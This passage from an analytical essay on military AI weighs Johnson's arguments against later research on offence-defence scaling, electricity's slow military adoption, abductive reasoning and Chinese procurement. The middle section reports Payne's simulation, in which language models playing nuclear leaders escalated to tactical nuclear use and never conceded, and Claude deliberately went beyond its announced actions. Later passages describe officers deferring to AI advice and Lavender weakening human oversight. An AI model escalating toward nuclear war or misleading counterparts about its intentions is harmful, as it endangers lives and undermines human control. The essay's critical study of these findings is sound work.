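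When both sides grow, the attacker benefits only up to a point. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of a land border, small armies leave gaps that an invader can slip through, but once the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border, extra invaders gain little. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling and expect it in software security too. Suppose an attacker and a defender use equally good AI tools to search a program with 100 flaws. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. If each side independently finds 10 per cent of the flaws, the attacker has about 9 to use. That number rises to 25 when each side finds 50 per cent, then falls to about 9 at 90 per cent and to zero at 100 per cent.

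Johnson was right that multiplying existing forces can upset a balance without any new weapon. But the danger may be greatest partway through the buildup, and more AI could later reduce it. Nobody knows where real drone swarms are in this progression. Garfinkel and Dafoe imagine a race that ends with swarms of billions. The pattern may not apply to Johnson's most serious case, the hunt for hidden nuclear missiles, because more drones help the searcher, while the defender's best response is probably better hiding places or more decoys.

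### How slowly electricity changed armed forces

Johnson and Horowitz both compared AI to electricity, but neither studied how electricity had affected armed forces. Ding and Dafoe (2021) studied this in *Engines of Power*. They argue that a general-purpose technology changes armed forces only after a long delay, through many separate uses and through its effect on industry.

Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, telegraphs, radio and a way to fire all of a ship's guns at once. Many people had expected a single decisive weapon. In 1911 an American magazine predicted that by 1950 waves of electricity would flash over hundreds of miles and consume everything in their path. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who championed electricity and invented more than 130 devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Electricity also helped factories mass-produce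 weapons. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year.

Navies have sometimes taken decades to adopt new technology. The Royal Navy introduced electric firing in the early 1870s, but only about half of its battle fleet had centrally directed guns by 1914. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, partly because captains saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

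Ding and Dafoe contrast electricity with the submarine, which has few uses outside war. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets. Those thirteen years are only slightly less than the fifteen the US Navy took to adopt radio, so the comparison does not show that each use of electricity spread slowly. Electricity did not spread across most military activities until the Second World War. By analogy, one military use of AI could spread within a few years while the wider transformation takes much longer.

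Ding and Dafoe also expect countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology to gain most of the benefits. Russia was the first to jam an enemy's radio in battle, in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for it to exploit electricity as Britain did. They therefore challenge Horowitz's scenario in which commercial AI spreads quickly and narrows the gap between armed forces, though they acknowledge that he offered it as only one possibility.

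Johnson expected "rapid proliferation and diffusion" of AI, but the technology he compared it with spread slowly and favoured countries that already had the industry to use it. Software may spread faster than dynamos did, but military adoption has still taken years. Delaporte (2026) reports in *Conversational AI as a Cognitive Accelerator* that Maven grew from image analysis in 2017 into a system that supports decisions in all the major US combatant commands and in NATO operations. That growth took about nine years, even though the US has one of the world's strongest AI industries.

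Freestone writes in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command* that the American company Palantir supplied its AI platform to Ukrainian personnel through a mobile app. A country can evidently also rely on an ally's AI industry, at least while the ally and the company are willing. Sharing of this kind spreads AI quickly, but it probably does more to strengthen the friends of the leading AI powers than to make military power more equal.

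### Whether machines can reason about war

Hunter and Bowen (2023) object to military AI on more fundamental grounds in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*. They argue that command depends on abductive reasoning, or inference to the best explanation, while machine learning is inductive and generalises from data. An officer whose enemy has shelled the same hill for ten mornings can predict an eleventh bombardment by induction. If the guns are silent that morning, the officer needs abduction to decide whether the enemy has run out of shells, withdrawn or set a trap. Hunter and Bowen say that neither kind of reasoning can replace the other, so more data and computing power will not make AI fit for command, even at the tactical level.

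Hunter and Bowen cite Johnson's 2019 article twice in their notes, close to a note on John Boyd, the theorist of the decision loop. They direct their argument at "military AI optimists", a label that doesn't fit Johnson well. By 2022 he was arguing that machines could not reliably make sense of war, and his own argument in *The AI Commander* relies on the human capacity for abductive reasoning. Hunter and Bowen's conclusion even supports one of his main fears. If governments are buying AI for command in the false belief that it can do the job, they are adopting unsafe systems too early, as Johnson warned.

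Wilcox and Metcalf, two instructors at the US Army War College, looked for this failure in practice. *AI Command and Staff* (2026) describes their exercises from July 2025, in which officers used a system built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In one, students had to respond to a Chinese cyberattack, and neither they nor the model mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf attribute this to the model's inability to reason abductively. But the students missed Taiwan too, and the lead facilitator had noticed that student proposals left it out once it was no longer prominent in the news. The students seem to have been generalising from recent experience, much as the model was.

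Their other exercise is more persuasive, although it concerns trust rather than logic. The model proposed a plan that ignored limits on resources, and the team adopted it. Half an hour into the game the players saw the flaw, but one of them still deferred to the model, saying "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and the model was much less capable than those of late 2026. The player's deference still illustrates the excessive trust that Johnson has worried about since he began writing about command.

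Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a much larger test, in which three general-purpose models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

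The games were alarming:

- In 95 per cent of them, both sides made nuclear threats or other nuclear signals.
- Claude reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent.
- All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice.
- After a nuclear move, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.
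- No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

The models' written reasoning is relevant to Hunter and Bowen's claim because the models regularly tried to explain surprising behaviour. When Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-knowledge, although Claude was doing it deliberately. In another game, Claude was well ahead near the deadline and concluded that GPT-5.2 was losing its resolve because it hadn't carried out a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

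These are inferences to an explanation, although they are wrong. Hunter and Bowen could reply that the models were only imitating explanations in their training data. But a commander needs to know how often the process gives the right answer, whatever it is called. Payne found the models' forecasts generally accurate until a deadline changed how an opponent played. That finding supports a warning about unreliability in new situations more than the claim that machines can never reason this way. Payne points out that people make the same mistake.

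In Payne's study, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with deadlines. Payne attributes the difference mainly to time pressure, but he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of its scenario. He also told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so some of the recklessness was part of the role. No people played the same games for comparison.

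His conclusion that conflict speeds up when each side finds the other credible has little evidence to support it. Two copies of Claude that found each other credible reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and finished on the seventh. But two copies of GPT-5.2, which also found each other credible, played for 40 turns, and two copies of Gemini, which did not, reached nuclear use on the first turn.

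Payne cites Johnson's 2023 work, not the 2019 article, for the argument that faster decisions and opaque machine reasoning could undermine deterrence. He groups it with other studies that had to theorise because they had no data on how AI systems decide. His simulation provides some such data and gives Johnson's fears about AI advice more support than they had in 2019. It cannot show how a government would respond to such advice, because the models played the heads of government.

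### What remains of the enabler argument

Most of this research concerns systems that Johnson did not expect to see soon. In his 2021 book he built his argument around narrow AI and took general AI to be decades away, if it was feasible at all. The models in Payne's games were not narrow, since they also write software and summarise documents, and nobody had designed them to run a nuclear crisis.

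An AI system with more uses is more of a general-purpose technology and still not a weapon in itself, which in one respect strengthens the comparison with electricity. The Pentagon embraced AI early as a "critical enabler", as Panter puts it in *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, which is about the period of generative AI.

General-purpose models undermine the idea that AI, as an enabler, improves a known list of military functions. The Pentagon could test Project Maven's original software by counting how many trucks it labelled correctly. But users can ask a general-purpose model to do things that nobody thought of when the armed forces bought it. Surveys of military applications, such as Johnson's, therefore date quickly, and no test before deployment can cover every use.

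Newer systems also help with planning. Delaporte describes how operators of the Maven system can question large databases in ordinary language and quickly get possible courses of action. In *Fighting with Data*, a monograph from the US Army War College Press, Pfaff (2026) proposes judging such systems not by speed but by whether they make the battlefield easier to understand, support sound reasoning under uncertainty and improve decisions through feedback. A test of reasoning would not apply to a radio, so the need for one here suggests how far AI has moved from the older enablers.

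A War on the Rocks article goes further, arguing that advanced AI should shape operational and strategic decisions even though people may be unable to understand its most decisive recommendations. It predicts that commanders will, in effect, carry out the machine's strategy.

The sociologist Anthony King takes nearly the opposite view. In his 2025 book *AI, Automation, and War*, he still sees military AI mainly as an aid to processing data. That fairly describes much of what Maven does, since querying a database is data processing however the operator phrases the question. King's view also helps correct the belief, which he called widespread in *AI At War* (2023), that AI is about to transform warfare as gunpowder and the atomic bomb did.

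But data processing can change who makes decisions. The Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, by Wilcox and William Barry, discusses Lavender, an Israeli system that produced an almost endless list of targets in Gaza. Lavender was supposed to work under deliberate human oversight, but Barry and Wilcox argue that people under the stress of combat handed their decisions over to it, and that this arguably led to more violence. They don't estimate what would have happened without Lavender, so the claim about violence is a judgement. If they are right about the oversight, though, a system that only sorts data had a large effect on the use of force, and King could be right about what most military AI does but understate its consequences.

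### Competition and instability

Recent publications provide evidence of the rivalry described in Johnson's conclusion. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, writes that China's recent military reforms have focused on "intelligentization", the use of AI-based weapons systems. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026), in *China's AI Arsenal*, describe China's rapid push to build AI into its armed forces and consider what this means for American security.

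Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied Chinese procurement records. One of its reports, from February 2026, examines thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese armed forces published in 2023 and 2024. Another draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from the same two years. These records are much firmer evidence than Johnson had in 2019, when writers on the subject relied heavily on official strategies and speeches.

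Procurement requests show what an armed force wants and contracts show what it has agreed to buy, but neither shows whether the product works or whether soldiers use it. Takagi's title raises the possibility that China expects too much of AI. If so, Chinese spending could alarm Washington without giving Beijing much of an advantage, which would fit Johnson's argument about perception.

The records provide even less evidence about instability, because two countries can spend heavily on the same technology for years and remain as deterred as before. To show that AI had made their relationship less stable, a researcher would need evidence that it had changed their behaviour, such as nuclear forces on higher alert, leaders who felt they had less time to decide, or a crisis that got worse because of an AI system. Crises do get worse in Payne's games, but the games involve no real governments,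 and the CSET studies of a real government don't cover a crisis. Johnson's claim that AI could destabilise relations between great powers therefore remains plausible but largely untested.

Governments have done little to limit military AI. They have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014, but the talks have not produced a treaty, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

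Rival states have kept taking part in talks on autonomous weapons, which is weak evidence against the idea that competition makes restraint impossible. But the talks have lasted longer than Maven took to grow from an image-labelling project into a system used across the US armed forces. Rules on autonomous weapons may also not cover much of what now worries Johnson. A system that recommends targets for an officer to approve might not count as an autonomous weapon, even if the officer approves everything it suggests.
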